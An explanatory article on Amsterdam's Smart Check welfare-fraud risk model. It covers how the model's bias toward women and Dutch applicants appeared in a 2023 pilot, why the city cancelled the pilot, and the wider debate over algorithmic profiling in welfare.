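In the spring and summer of 2023 (sources differ on the exact months), Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports doesn't say how many errors were found in the pilot, but it reports that flagged applications were about as likely to need investigating as under the old process.

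The extra flags may have arisen because cases worth investigating were more common in the training data than among new applications. If they made up half the training cases but only 7% of new applications, and nothing else has changed, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. The tool will then flag many people whose applications are probably fine. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since 2022, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

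Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be more convincing, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty.

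The city's own evaluation was more favourable. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' findings, and part of the reason may be that the two evaluations used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' decisions on earlier applicants. According to the joint investigation, however, a person reviewed the same applications.

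In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The team couldn't say with certainty that the model didn't discriminate, and he later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very hard to justify. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

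The public register lists the tool as out of use. Yet its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do. The register does not report what happened in the pilot.

### What one pilot can show

The pilot is good evidence that a tool can pass a bias test on one set of applications and fail on the next. This matters for any organisation that tests a tool once before launch and publishes the result. The pilot is also evidence that careful preparation doesn't guarantee a working tool, because the city had consulted experts, assessed the effects on human rights, chosen a model that people could inspect and corrected the gap it found.

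Amsterdam's attempt is much weaker evidence that nobody can build a fair welfare tool, because the city tried one model, one correction and one threshold on a few months of applications. To find out what went wrong, a city would need to have caseworkers and the tool screen the same applications, and have investigators judge them without knowing whether caseworkers or the tool had flagged them. It would also have to investigate some applications that neither had flagged.

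Amsterdam was unusually open about its model and gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents, but privacy law stopped it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its own bias report.

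Few other cases are available for comparison. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems remain rare. People on both sides of the debate over welfare algorithms therefore cite Smart Check more confidently than a single pilot justifies.

### The Participation Council's objection

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the Council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city lacked transparency and democratic control over its algorithms, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

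The team removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The website openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as "crucial" to the tool's development. The Council changed the model, but the city rejected its main advice, and the alderman stopped the project 20 months later for a narrower reason. Even an unbiased pilot would not have resolved the objections about privacy and democratic control.

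Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that the Council would never have agreed because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but their fear was reasonable after the childcare affair. The argument about proportionality is more debatable. If fraud is rare, a more accurate tool could spare more honest people an investigation, which was the city's reason for building one. The target outcome also included mistakes that weren't fraud.

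The people these tools screen may view them differently from the general public, so officials can't treat public opinion as a guide to their views. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK about AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Amsterdam heard recipients' perspective directly from the Participation Council, which the city abolished in 2024.

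### Stop, or keep improving it?

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, argues that cancelling it was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff.

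Their point about the caseworkers is right, but it doesn't show that the city should have continued. In the pilot, the model leaned against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers did, and flagged more people. Based on Lighthouse Reports' figures, applicants had little to gain from another year of testing on live cases. The city could have kept improving the model on past applications, as it had in 2022, without exposing anyone to an investigation.

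De Zwart opposed the project on broader grounds. He told the city in November 2023 that the tool carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He asks why the city doesn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, so that the people it flags are offered money rather than investigated.

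Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to launch, after officials had worked on it for years. She thinks questions such as when profiling is justified are political and can't be settled with a checklist.

Other outsiders disagree about whether such tools belong in welfare at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow profiling of recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by public bodies and has called on them to stop using it in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

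A ban on algorithms would not remove bias from human decisions. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October 2026 on an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency. The analysis found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had known of the analysis since December. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its own welfare staff after the pilot, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
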